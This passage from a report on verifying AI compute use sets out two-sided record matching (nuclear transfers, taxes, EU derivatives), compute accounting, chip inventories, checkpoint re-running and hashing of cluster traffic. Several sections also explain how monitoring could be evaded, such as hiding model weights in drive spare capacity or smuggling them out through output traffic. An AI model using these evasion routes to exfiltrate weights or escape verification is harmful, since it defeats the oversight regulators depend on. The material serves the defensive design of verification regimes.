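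Comparing records of everything that crosses a site's boundary goes further than comparing declared transfers, but it would need network recording devices that neither party could bypass. Sites that train one model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so inspectors might have to check random samples. The links between sites are also difficult to secure. Both sites must hash the data in the same form, because if equipment at the boundary decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, their hashes will differ even when both sites are honest.

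The scheme works better for training than for serving customers, because answers to customers have to leave the monitored sites. A service sending out 10 megabytes of text and images a second would send 810 GB, the size of the whole model, in less than a day. An insider who could hide data in 1% of that output would need about 94 days to smuggle out the model, or about 47 days for an 8-bit version. Carrying it out on a disk would be faster and wouldn't use the network.

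### What hosts disclose about custody

Amazon's Bedrock, described earlier, hosts models for outside developers. A developer can't read the logs of the accounts that hold its model, so it would have to get the list for the "later copies" row of the paired record from Amazon. A verifier should therefore ask Amazon directly.

Tinfoil discloses more about the files themselves, since its documentation shows how to tie a hosted model to an exact public version. One of its examples is Google's Gemma. Anyone can download Gemma's weights, and Google doesn't keep a list of recipients against which to check Tinfoil's entry. The record establishes which model the host is running, but it doesn't show who else has a copy.

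An organization hosting confidential weights could publish the same kind of hash. The hash wouldn't reveal the weights, and the developer could confirm that it matched the files sent. The number and location of the copies are more sensitive because they help an attacker choose a target, so hosts are more likely to show them to a verifier than to the public.

### Evidence that a copy is gone

A provider's delete log and signed statement can't prove that every copy is gone. Even a delete command run in good faith often only marks a file's space as free. But the log and statement are useful if the provider later turns out to have lied, because they record a specific false claim.

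Destroying the encryption key is quicker than deleting each copy of the weights. If every copy is encrypted with one key and the only place that holds the key erases it, all the copies become unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. The verifier then has to account for one small secret instead of many large files. WCM's renewal rule relies on this, but Siddique cautions that its software marking a key as wiped doesn't establish that the machine has cleared the key from memory. Any decrypted weights a provider had saved would also remain usable.

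Cryptographers have a stronger test for a single device. The verifier disconnects it from the network, sends it enough random data to fill its storage, then asks for a hash of that data combined with a new random number. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that had kept the weights couldn't store all of the data and couldn't produce the right hash. A 30-terabyte drive that accepts 5 GB a second takes 100 minutes to fill.

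The check may not cover the entire drive, because solid-state drives keep spare capacity that the computer can't normally address, often several percent of the total. On a 30-terabyte drive, 3% is 900 GB, which is more than the model needs. A provider that had modified the drive's internal software could hide the weights there and still pass. Shredding the drive in front of an inspector is more convincing, but it only proves that the weights on that drive are gone.

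## How well two-sided reporting has worked for nuclear material, taxes and derivatives

Governments have compared two parties' records of uranium shipments, taxable sales and financial contracts for years. Their experience gives some idea of how often honestly kept records differ, and of what people do when they learn that someone is comparing their records.

### Nuclear shipments and receipts

When nuclear material moves from one facility to another under IAEA safeguards, the agency should receive a report of the shipment and a report of the receipt. If the material crosses a border, the reports come from different countries. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets out the usual rules. A country must send each report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the material moved. The report identifies the batch (a quantity of material that a facility handles as one unit), the date,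 the origin and the destination. The exporting country also notifies the IAEA of larger exports, normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping, so the agency knows which receipt to expect.

The IAEA calls the comparison transit matching. Its software pairs the reports that agree, and its staff check the rest by hand. According to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the IAEA received reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, about 500,000 of them transfers. The software could match about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries. These figures are ten years old, and the IAEA doesn't appear to have published newer ones.

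When the software can't match a transfer, staff may still find the other report themselves, but this takes time. Gilligan and colleagues don't say how many of the 500,000 transfers crossed a border. If a tenth did, staff would have to look at about 60,000 transfers a year, more than 60% of them international.

Many of the mismatches arise because the recipient may give a batch its own name, or weigh the material and get a slightly different result. Facilities may also use different codes for the same kind of material. Some of the unmatched international transfers involve the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which report these transfers voluntarily. One of these states may report a shipment that the recipient doesn't report, or leave out details that the software needs.

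Other mismatches come from ordinary mishaps. In February 2016, officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, Euratom (the European nuclear inspectorate) and the IAEA met at Oak Ridge and worked through cases involving an imaginary country called Neptune. In one, Neptune reported an export to a facility that had already been decommissioned. In another, it reported an export and learned two weeks later that the ship had broken down and returned with the cargo.

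Most of the remedies that came out of the meeting are simple. The recipient should report the sender's batch name as well as the sender's weight, and correct the weight later as described earlier. Each country should have a named contact for unmatched transfers, with an email address that stays the same when the staff change. Each country should also match its domestic transfers before reporting them. Gilligan and colleagues also suggest that the IAEA tell countries exactly what is wrong with each unmatched report, and consider publishing the number of unmatched transfers by country. Unmatched transfers get harder to resolve with age, and some have stayed open for decades.

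*Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg, 2015) proposed using the container's identification number as well as the batch name to match records. The IAEA didn't require countries to report this number, but it travels with the material, so it could link two batch names that don't agree.

The IAEA sends each country a list of its unmatched imports every quarter and a fuller statement twice a year. It leaves out amounts below about 0.002 of a "significant quantity". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the cut-off is about 16 grams. Five hundred unmatched transfers of that size would add up to 8 kg. A small residual of compute that recurs every quarter can add up in the same way.

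The volume of nuclear trade makes transit matching hard to avoid. The United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s, according to *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018). The United States relies on transit matching to help confirm that these exports arrive.

For AI, the main lesson is that the two parties should share identifiers but measure quantities separately. A hosting provider could give every reservation a number, and the developer could attach that number to each job it runs but report the hours recorded by its own scheduler. For weight transfers, the hash of the weights already serves as a shared identifier.

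The IAEA has listed distributed ledgers, in which several parties hold copies of one shared record, among the possible tools for transit matching, which pairs senders' reports of nuclear material shipments with recipients' reports. A ledger could end the confusion over names. But the sender and recipient would each need to enter their own measurement, because if they merely approve the same entry, there is no second record to compare with the first.

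The gap between 95% and 25% also suggests that matching will be harder when a developer rents chips abroad. A regulator can require companies in its own country to use a single format, but has to negotiate one with other countries. Voluntary reporting by the nuclear-weapon states also lowers the international figure, so the gap can't be attributed to differences in format alone.

### Taxes that leave two records

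Comparing both parties' reports on nuclear material mostly turns up clerical problems. Tax records are better evidence of how people behave when they could gain from a false report.

Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of imports from Hong Kong in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). An importer in China could save money by understating a shipment's value, while the exporter in Hong Kong had no such tax to avoid. For each extra percentage point of tax on a product, the value in Hong Kong's records rose by about 3% relative to the value in China's, a pattern that clerical errors alone shouldn't produce.

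Fisman and Wei also found signs that importers had put goods in the wrong category. If China taxes one kind of machine part at 40% and a similar kind at 20%, an importer who declares the first kind as the second creates a shortfall in one category and a surplus in the other. The gap for a product was smaller when China taxed closely related products more heavily, as expected if importers were misclassifying goods. The method can detect this pattern across many products, but it can't prove that a particular importer lied.

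A value-added tax (VAT) gives the seller a reason to hide a sale and a business buyer a reason to report it. Suppose a Chilean mill sells flour to a bakery for 1,000 pesos and adds 190 pesos of VAT, which the mill owes to the government. The bakery can subtract those 190 pesos from the VAT it owes on its bread, but only if it has the mill's invoice. The person who buys the bread can't deduct anything and has little reason to ask for a receipt, so the bakery can hide that sale more easily.

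In *No Taxation without Information* (2015), Dina Pomeranz tested this reasoning with two randomised experiments among more than 400,000 Chilean firms. In one, the tax authority sent letters telling randomly chosen firms that it would monitor them more closely. The letters had less effect on sales between firms, which leave invoices on both sides, than on sales to consumers. Pomeranz concludes that the paper trail was already deterring evasion. The evidence is indirect because the experiment couldn't count the false reports that firms would have made without the invoices.

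In the other experiment, the authority warned some small firms suspected of evasion that it would audit them. Their suppliers then paid more VAT, while their customers did not. This fits the theory, because a firm that expects an audit wants invoices for everything it bought, and those invoices expose its suppliers' sales.

Evidence from Ecuador is less encouraging. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines firms that reported less revenue than other parties' records suggested. After the tax authority told the firms about the discrepancy, those that amended their returns reported more revenue, matching the authority's estimate when it gave them one. But they also reported 96 cents more in costs for every extra dollar of revenue.

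A firm that added $100,000 of revenue in this way would add only $4,000 of taxable profit. At a tax rate of 25%, it would owe an extra $1,000 instead of $25,000. Some of the costs may have been real ones the firm had previously left out, but the authority had much less information to check them against.

A developer could do the same with compute. The provider's bill corresponds to revenue, and the small experiments recorded only in the developer's log correspond to costs. The earlier reconciliation left 0.6 million accelerator-hours unexplained. If the developer learned of the gap and offset it as fully as the Ecuadorian firms did, it would claim 576,000 more hours of experiments, leaving only 24,000 unexplained. The verifier would have learned very little, even though the records would almost match.

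This is a strong reason to collect both sets of records before either party sees the other's, and to keep a copy of the developer's first version. If the developer adds jobs later, the verifier should ask for evidence created when those jobs ran, such as output files or hardware readings. An honest developer may well have forgotten some experiments, so a late entry isn't proof of fraud.

Verifiers could borrow another test from the Hong Kong study. If unexplained hours come from honest mistakes, they shouldn't increase as a developer's declared run approaches a legal threshold. If a rule covers training but not answering users' requests, an unusual surplus of hours recorded as answering requests would deserve attention. Fisman and Wei could compare many products, but few developers train models near the thresholds, so a verifier might need years of data to see a pattern.

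VAT works partly because business buyers want receipts so they can reclaim the tax. A developer that hides a compute rental from an AI regulator may similarly want to deduct the cost from its taxable profits, so tax records could reveal a provider missing from its declaration. Neither party to an illicit transfer of model weights wants a receipt, much as a shopper paying cash for bread has no tax reason to ask for one. A regulator could give recipients a reason to want a record by allowing hosting providers to serve a covered model only if they hold a transfer record signed by the developer. This would help with companies that operate openly, but not with thieves.

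### Derivatives in the European Union

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Since 2014, an EU law called EMIR has required both parties to report each contract to a trade repository, a company that stores the reports for regulators. The rule applies to companies established in the EU, so a contract with a company outside the EU may produce only one report. A company has one business day to report that it has signed, changed or ended a contract.

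The repository first tries to pair the two reports, which depends on both parties using the same trade identifier. It checks whether the details match only after pairing them, so it can pair reports that give different prices.

The system had a poor start. Only 40% of reported swaps, a common kind of derivative, matched properly, according to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) provided this figure, the first official one, in response to a freedom of information request.

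Slides for ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026) put the system's total for the year at 13.8 billion events, such as new contracts and changes to old ones, reported by 184,000 companies. Approximate figures in the report show that the share of one-sided records has fallen sharply since mid-2024.

| Problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open trades without matching reports from both parties | 30% | 10–12% |
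| Open positions, which can combine several trades, with the same problem | 55% | 10–12% |
| Reports that the repository couldn't pair | 30% | 10–12% |
| New trades without matching reports from both parties | 50% | Below 20% |

ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025) counts open trades "for which there is no reporting from both sides". The figures in the table therefore show whether both reports exist, not whether their details agree. With about 35 million open records, even a 10% failure rate would leave roughly 3.5 million to sort out.

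Some of the improvement followed new EU reporting rules in 2024, which introduced a common electronic template and a standard product identifier. About 12 million open contracts needed new reports, and the repositories at first rejected around 20% of submissions, according to ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025). By February 2025, they were rejecting between 1% and 2.5%. A new system for reporting compute would probably also produce many false alarms in its first year, so it would be unwise to judge developers or the method by those results.

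Reports can fail to pair because the two companies use different identifiers. DTCC's commentary *ESMA’s 2025 Report on the Quality and Use of Data* also points to problems in how companies record contracts, process later changes and communicate with the other party. DTCC sells software that looks for such errors, so it has an interest in making them sound urgent, but the list is plausible. For example, if two companies agree to extend a contract and only one reports the change, their records will disagree even though both reported the original contract correctly.

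A related EU law covers securities financing, in which companies lend securities or borrow money against them. S&P Global (2025) reports that 35% of the identifiers for these trades appeared in only one party's reports at the end of 2024, compared with about 40% in mid-2023. The share fell during 2025, but ESMA still considered the number of one-sided records too high. The two parties' reports also still often differed on the loan and its collateral.

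Eighteen national regulators contacted 86 companies about 228 problems with derivatives reports. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half in 149 cases, or 65%. ESMA credits much of this to the follow-up. But it had no comparison group of similar companies that regulators hadn't contacted, and companies were still adjusting to the new reporting format, so it is hard to tell how much the follow-up helped.

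When two companies report different numbers of trades, the regulator can't tell from the reports which one made the mistake. It may have to question both, and if they are in different countries, two regulators have to get involved. A compute verifier should expect the same problem. A missing allocation might be the provider's error, so it would be unfair to start by accusing the developer.

The law also lets a company delegate its reporting. If a small manufacturer asks its bank to report for both of them, the reports should pair easily, but only because the bank wrote both. If a hosting provider filled in a developer's compute declaration, agreement between their records would be falsely reassuring in the same way.

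Derivatives records have been useful despite their errors. During the energy crisis of 2022–2023, national regulators checked them almost daily to monitor the crisis's effect on markets. But the European Central Bank still finds that errors limit its analysis of risk. Detecting whether one developer has hidden a training run would require much more accurate records than monitoring a whole market does.

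### What made matching work

| Condition | Nuclear transfers | Taxes and customs | EU derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common identifier | Batch name, if both parties use the same one | Invoice for VAT, but only a product category in the Hong Kong study | Trade identifier |
| Opposed interests | Not by design | Strong between firms that pay VAT, weak in sales to consumers | Strong over the contract, weak over the report |
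| Penalties | Diplomatic pressure, and possible action by the IAEA's board | Extra tax, audits and fines | Few fines |
| False alarms | Share unknown; software fails on about 5% of domestic and 75% of international transfers | Share unknown for individual shipments | Share unknown; 10–12% of reports lack a pair |

Common identifiers help mainly by reducing false alarms. Suppose one transaction in 1,000 is dishonest and always causes a mismatch, while 10% of honest transactions also fail to match. Out of 1,000 transactions, the verifier would have about 101 mismatches to investigate, and only one would be dishonest. If better identifiers cut the mismatch rate for honest transactions to 1%, the verifier would have about 11 mismatches and could spend about nine times as long on each.

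None of these systems provides a reliable figure for the share of mismatches that involve deliberate deception. The IAEA does, however, call an inconsistency between records a "discrepancy" and reserve "anomaly" for an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that stops it from reaching a conclusion about a country. A compute verifier could use similar labels so that a typing error isn't automatically treated as suspected deception. It would also deal with far fewer companies than ESMA does, so it could ask about every large mismatch.

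Opposed interests matter more than shared identifiers for catching lies, because an identifier can match two false reports as easily as two true ones. Compute billing has the same protection as VAT between firms, since the two parties gain from misreporting in opposite directions. The developer's account of how it used the hours is more like the costs that firms reported in Ecuador, which the tax authority could not easily check against other parties' records. An illicit transfer of weights is like a cash sale of bread, because neither party has a reason to report it.

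It is unclear whether two-sided reporting needs large fines to work. In 2024, national regulators took only two enforcement actions over derivatives reporting, one in Finland and one in Germany. The fines totaled €90,000, or about half a euro for each company that reported that year. In 2023, regulators took seven actions and imposed €342,705 in fines. The records still improved, probably because many of the errors were honest mistakes that companies could correct once someone pointed them out.

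Regulators imposed no penalties in securities financing from 2020 to 2023, and there were persistent problems with pairing the two parties' reports. But derivatives had a similar share of unpaired reports in mid-2024 despite some fines, so the comparison doesn't show that penalties improve pairing.

Two-sided reporting is less effective against deliberate misreporting. When Ecuador's tax authority sent letters to firms, some corrected the figure it could check, but they didn't pay much more tax. A compute regulator could reasonably waive penalties for mistakes that a developer corrects promptly, and reserve heavy penalties for invented jobs and hidden accounts. It would also need to check the corrections, since a developer that risks nothing by amending its log can keep trying explanations until one fits.

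## What to do when there is no independent second record

Matching records are useful only if someone other than the developer kept the second one and would have lost something by falsifying it. A developer that owns its cluster has no such counterparty, and one that rents from an affiliate has a counterparty with similar interests. Even separate companies can agree on a false record. A developer can also split its work among several providers, each of which keeps an honest record of a part that looks harmless.

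When there is no independent second record, the verifier needs evidence other than the paperwork between the two companies. It can get this from chip and electricity suppliers, employees, and instruments at the site.

### Owned and affiliated clusters

A developer that owns its chips writes both the allocation log and the scheduler log, so a match between them proves very little. Google, for example, trained its first Gemini models on chips it designed itself.

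Some outsiders still hold relevant records. The chip seller has invoices and serial numbers, the electricity company has meter readings, and the landlord, if there is one, knows how much power the building can take. These companies have commercial reasons to keep accurate records.

Suppose a developer owns 10,000 H100s and each one, with its share of cooling and networking, uses 1.4 kilowatts when busy. Running them all continuously for 90 days would use about 30 gigawatt-hours. An electricity bill for half that amount would suggest that the chips were idle much of the time, while a bill for the full amount would show that they were busy but not what they were doing. Baker and colleagues therefore treat financial audits and suppliers' information as supplements to other checks.

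Affiliation is a matter of degree. A provider with a small stake in a developer may still insist on correct invoices. But if one parent company owns both, an overcharge to one is income for the other, so the parent loses nothing. The verifier should ask who would be worse off if the figure were wrong.

If the provider has other customers, the verifier can also check how it accounts for its total capacity, because it can sell each chip-hour only once. Suppose the provider has 50,000 chips, or 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. It attributes 21.6 million to its affiliate, 80 million to other customers and 6.4 million to idle time and repairs. If it understated the affiliate's share by 5 million hours, it would have to add those hours to the other two categories. The other customers have their own invoices, so the verifier can send them blank confirmation requests. It can also compare the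 idle hours with power readings.

### Records that agree and still mislead

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. Trustees supposedly held the money at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said Wirecard wasn't a customer and that the documents bearing their names were false. Press reports at the time said that for several years Wirecard's auditor, EY, relied on documents and screenshots from the company and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly about an earlier account.

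The banks in this case were honest, and the forgery worked only while nobody reached them. So a compute verifier should find the provider's contact details itself and question someone who doesn't manage the developer's account.

Direct contact would have helped less with the telecom capacity swaps of around 2001. Several companies, including Qwest and Global Crossing, sold each other long-term rights to use their fibre-optic networks, often in paired deals of similar value. Some companies counted the sale as revenue immediately and spread the cost of the purchase over many years. If two companies each paid the other $100 million for 20-year rights, each could show $100 million of revenue and $5 million of cost in the first year, although neither had gained any cash.

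The contracts were real and the payments matched, so a confirmation letter would have shown the right figure. But the accounts misled investors about what the deals meant. US regulators later took action against both companies, and Qwest restated its accounts.

Two developers with their own clusters could exchange computing time. If their contract offsets one side's hours against the other's, the invoice may be close to zero even if each developer used millions of hours on the other's cluster. Whatever the net payment, the verifier should ask how many hours each side supplied and on which machines. It should also treat a label that appears in both parties' records, such as "inference", as a description they agreed on, which may be false.

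If both parties deliberately write the same false entry, comparing their documents can't reveal it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies work together to deceive the verifier. Part of the paper's solution is to have monitoring devices on the cluster's network capture the evidence. The verifier receives signed hashes of the data, and the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks for the data from March, it must match the hashes from March, so the operator can't rewrite the evidence after being questioned. Any false entry in the logs would also have to fit what the devices captured.

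Cankaya also argues that the verifier doesn't need to catch every violation. An operator that wants to keep its cheating secret should be deterred if:

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If cheating is worth $1 billion and exposure would cost $5 billion, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. But nobody has a reliable value for the gain from a secret AI model, and the expected cost falls if the operator can blame a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating mismatches that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

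Employees are another source of evidence, because falsifying a record usually requires several people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a group of ten, it would be less than 10%. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their chances of reporting aren't independent, and these figures mainly illustrate how the chance of a report rises with the size of the group.

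Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant staff to private meetings in a building that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Staff could also read the declarations about their own work and point out anything false. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported about $600 million in whistleblower awards for 2023. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively easy to start but are unsure how well they work. They expect the programmes to become less effective if AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a cluster is doing.

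### Four providers, each below the threshold

Suppose a developer rents chips from four providers, and each provider correctly estimates that its chips performed 4 × 10^24 FLOP for this customer. Every invoice is accurate and every pair of records matches. The total, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, but each provider sees only 40% of the threshold amount and so has no reason to raise an alarm.

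To find the total, someone first has to establish that the four accounts belong to one customer. Banks make similar checks when they open an account, under "know your customer" rules. A compute provider would record the customer's legal name, its registration number and the people or companies that control it. If the customer is a reseller, the provider would also need to find out who uses the chips. Providers would then all use the same identifier for each customer, such as the 20-character legal entity identifier that companies already use in derivatives reports.

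Somebody then has to add up the providers' figures. It makes more sense for each provider to report to the verifier than to send its customer list to the other providers, because they are competitors and the list contains valuable information. Cryptographic methods may allow the figures to be added without disclosing each one.

The reporting floor has to be well below the legal threshold. If providers reported only customers above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, none of the four in this example would report to the verifier. With a floor of 10^24, all four would. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 accelerator-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour, so most small customers would still be exempt. Setting the floor in accelerator-hours would be simpler, since providers know those exactly.

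A total of 1.6 × 10^25 doesn't prove that the developer crossed the threshold, because the total may cover four separate models that each fall below it. If the four sites trained one model at the same time, they must have exchanged data throughout the run. If training moved from one provider to the next, the partly trained model must have moved too, and the verifier can look for that transfer in the providers' records.

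*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better methods of distributed training could let several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips do a large run together. Violators of an agreement banning large runs would probably train this way, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The same report proposes limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text answers but not the updates that training requires. Inspectors would need physical access to check the links but wouldn't need to see any code. This would make it harder to combine sites, so the verifier would depend less on adding up reports.

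### Counting the chips first

Each of these checks needs a reliable total. A chip inventory supplies one by listing every AI chip, its owner and its location. Unlike model weights, chips can't be copied, so inspectors can draw up a balance for them as they do for uranium.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to check the list. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they gave inspectors access.

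The other method is for chips to prove their location remotely by answering signals from servers in known places. A reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds can't have come from more than 300 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. But each chip would need to protect the secret key it uses to sign its replies, and according to the report, current chips are probably not secure enough.

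Both methods follow the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a data centre can be small or look like another kind of building. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips from the time they leave the factory until they are destroyed.

Sampling works well for large diversions. If 5,000 of a declared 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors who choose 59 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. This assumes they can recognise a substitute, which isn't trivial, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case show. A diversion of this size would matter because 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

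Chips that companies bought before the inventory began are harder to account for. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. If a new registry missed 1% of 2 million chips, those 20,000 chips could perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about six times the EU's threshold. An inventory is therefore much stronger evidence about a known cluster than about a whole country.

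### Compute accounting

Once the verifier knows how many chips there are, it can begin the compute accounting introduced earlier, which checks that the chip-hours not accounted for in the developer's register of jobs are too few for a forbidden run.

The verifier first calculates how long the chips could have run. For the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, that is 21.6 million accelerator-hours in 90 days. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier find out how many of those hours were active by putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server, and protect the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also look for unmetered cables and generators.

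The verifier then has to decide how many hours each declared job explains. Baker and colleagues give three methods, which it can partly combine.

| Method | Total to be explained | Credit for a declared job | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | The hours that a well-run cluster would have needed | An honest but slow developer falls short |
| Infer operations from power | Energy used × operations per unit of energy | The job's operations, with an allowance for repeated ones | Chips' energy efficiency varies from job to job |
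| Match physical patterns | Active chip-hours | The hours in which power or data traffic fits the job | The verifier needs a trustworthy example of the pattern |

The first method uses this formula:

Hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose the developer declares a run of 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP, which really took 15 million hours at 40% utilisation. If the verifier assumes that a competent developer would have reached 50%, it accepts only 12 million hours, and an honest developer has 3 million hours left to explain. If the verifier assumes 40%, it accepts all 15 million. But a developer that had really reached 50% would then have 3 million spare hours, enough for 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared computation.

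The assumed utilisation has to be low enough to avoid false alarms but high enough to leave little room for hidden work. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice for the particular model and cluster, and giving technical help to developers that fall short of it. They note that developers commonly reach about 50% in training, which limits how much a secretly efficient developer could gain. But their estimates across all kinds of work and hardware range from below 1% to about 90%, so one standard figure won't work for every job.

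The second method avoids guessing how well the developer ran its cluster, but it requires knowing the chip's energy efficiency. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second while drawing 600 watts performs about 6.7 × 10^11 operations per joule. If that figure is 10% too high, the estimate of total compute will also be 10% too high. Efficiency depends on the number format, the amount of data moving through memory, the clock speed and the cooling. The weather can also matter, as Meta noticed while training Llama 3, when its chips' throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The method works better for serving users' requests than for training, because training often involves recomputation.

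Whichever method the verifier uses, some hours will remain unexplained. The verifier has to set the permitted amount low enough to allow for other gaps, since a developer might combine leftover hours on a known cluster with an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing half the limit for each kind of gap. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, unexplained hours on the known clusters could then provide at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 60% utilisation that is 2.3 million chip-hours, or 11% of the 10,000-chip cluster's total for the quarter. For a 100,000-chip cluster it is only 1.1%.

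Under this proposal, if the residual is too large, the verifier would ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious jobs or machines more closely. It could then run more intrusive tests and, in an extreme case, demand that the developer switch off some of its chips. An honest developer with poor logs might find this expensive, but that would at least encourage it to keep better ones.

Cankaya doubts that aggregate figures such as a model's total FLOP are enough. He wants evidence that identifies every piece of AI work, because some rules might forbid particular uses of a model, and those uses can take very little compute. His case is strong for such rules, but a rule about large training runs is easier to check, because a violation needs so many hours that it should leave a visible gap.

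### Re-running part of the work

Compute accounting fails if the declared jobs are made up, so the verifier repeats some of them. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the earlier one with the declared data and code, and checks whether the result approximately matches the later one. For a model that answers requests, the verifier can rerun a random sample of requests and compare the answers with the recorded ones.

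Suppose the declared run of 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the verifier repeats 50 of them. This requires about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 500 H100s about two months at 40% utilisation. If 5% of the segments are false and each false one fails the test, the verifier has about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are false, the chance is about 40%. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend cheaper tests on every segment as well.

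A successful repetition shows that the declared work could have produced the declared result, but it doesn't quite show that the developer did that work, because someone might have constructed the checkpoints another way. To rule this out, the verifier can require the developer to start from verifiably random weights and use the training data in a verifiably random order. It can also test whether each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data to the expected degree. Choi and other researchers have done limited tests of some of these requirements, and Baker and colleagues warn that new attacks remain possible. Baker and colleagues also think it would be hard to detect a developer that exaggerated how much arithmetic a genuine job needed, which would matter a great deal for the accounts.

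Repeating an honestly declared computation may give slightly different results because of rounding. In some training experiments, these differences have been small compared with the signs of a false declaration. A trained model's outputs are easier to reproduce exactly if the developer records the model's settings and the verifier uses the same arithmetic.

Finding somewhere to do all this is harder. The verifier would handle the developer's weights, data and code, so both sides would have to trust the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this requirement "a tall order". The developer might control what information leaves the building while the verifier supplies and secures the machines.

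In the earlier example, only the developer's log described 1.5 million hours of experiments. Repeating a logged experiment would be an improvement because the verifier could test whether it produced its recorded output. The verifier would still need an independent measure of total compute use, because repetition wouldn't reveal work that the developer had left out of the log.

### Recording the traffic in and out of a cluster

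*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a second record that doesn't depend on a commercial counterparty. A device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world would hash everything that passed through it and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stored the original data.

The verifier could later choose a hash at random and require the operator to produce the data behind it. The operator would send the users' requests and the model's answers to a secure facility, which would repeat the work and check that the hash matched. If enough of these checks succeeded, the verifier could conclude that the declared work had occupied the cluster and left little time for anything else.

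Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The operator might try to hide messages in the technical details of the traffic, so the device would overwrite those details with random numbers that both sides had helped to generate, and release the data on a fixed schedule. The verifier might try to smuggle out secrets along with the hashes, so a simple optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier received.

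This is a design, and nobody has measured its error rates. Its main figures are calculations:

- If 0.1% of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one with a probability of 96%, however much traffic there was.
- A cluster of 100,000 chips that sent out 200 million tokens a second would produce at most about 1,260 petabytes of data a year, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Hard drives for that amount would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

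Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They note that others have already built traffic-cleaning devices that work at the higher speed. Closing the gap looks like an engineering task, but somebody still has to build the whole device and have specialists attack it.

The weakest part of the design is the content of the model's answers. Honest repetitions differ slightly and unpredictably, so the verifier has to tolerate some variation, and an operator could use that tolerance to hide information in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, leaking the 810 GB model from the earlier example would take about 45 hours. They see making computation more exactly repeatable as the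 main remedy.

The hashes would give the verifier a dated list of everything that crossed the boundary, which the operator couldn't revise later as it could a paper record. For a developer that owns its cluster, this would partly replace the missing provider's log. But the device wouldn't see traffic between chips inside the building, so it couldn't directly detect a secret training run, though it would make it hard to take the resulting model out unnoticed. Compute accounting would be needed to detect a model that the developer trained and used entirely inside the site.

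All this assumes that no data can get in or out except through the device, and the verifier needs a great deal of physical access to ensure that. Cankaya's overview of such a system includes continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch. The verifier would also use sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, and inspectors would examine random samples of the hardware. He thinks the whole system should cost less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

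### Measuring the current a GPU draws

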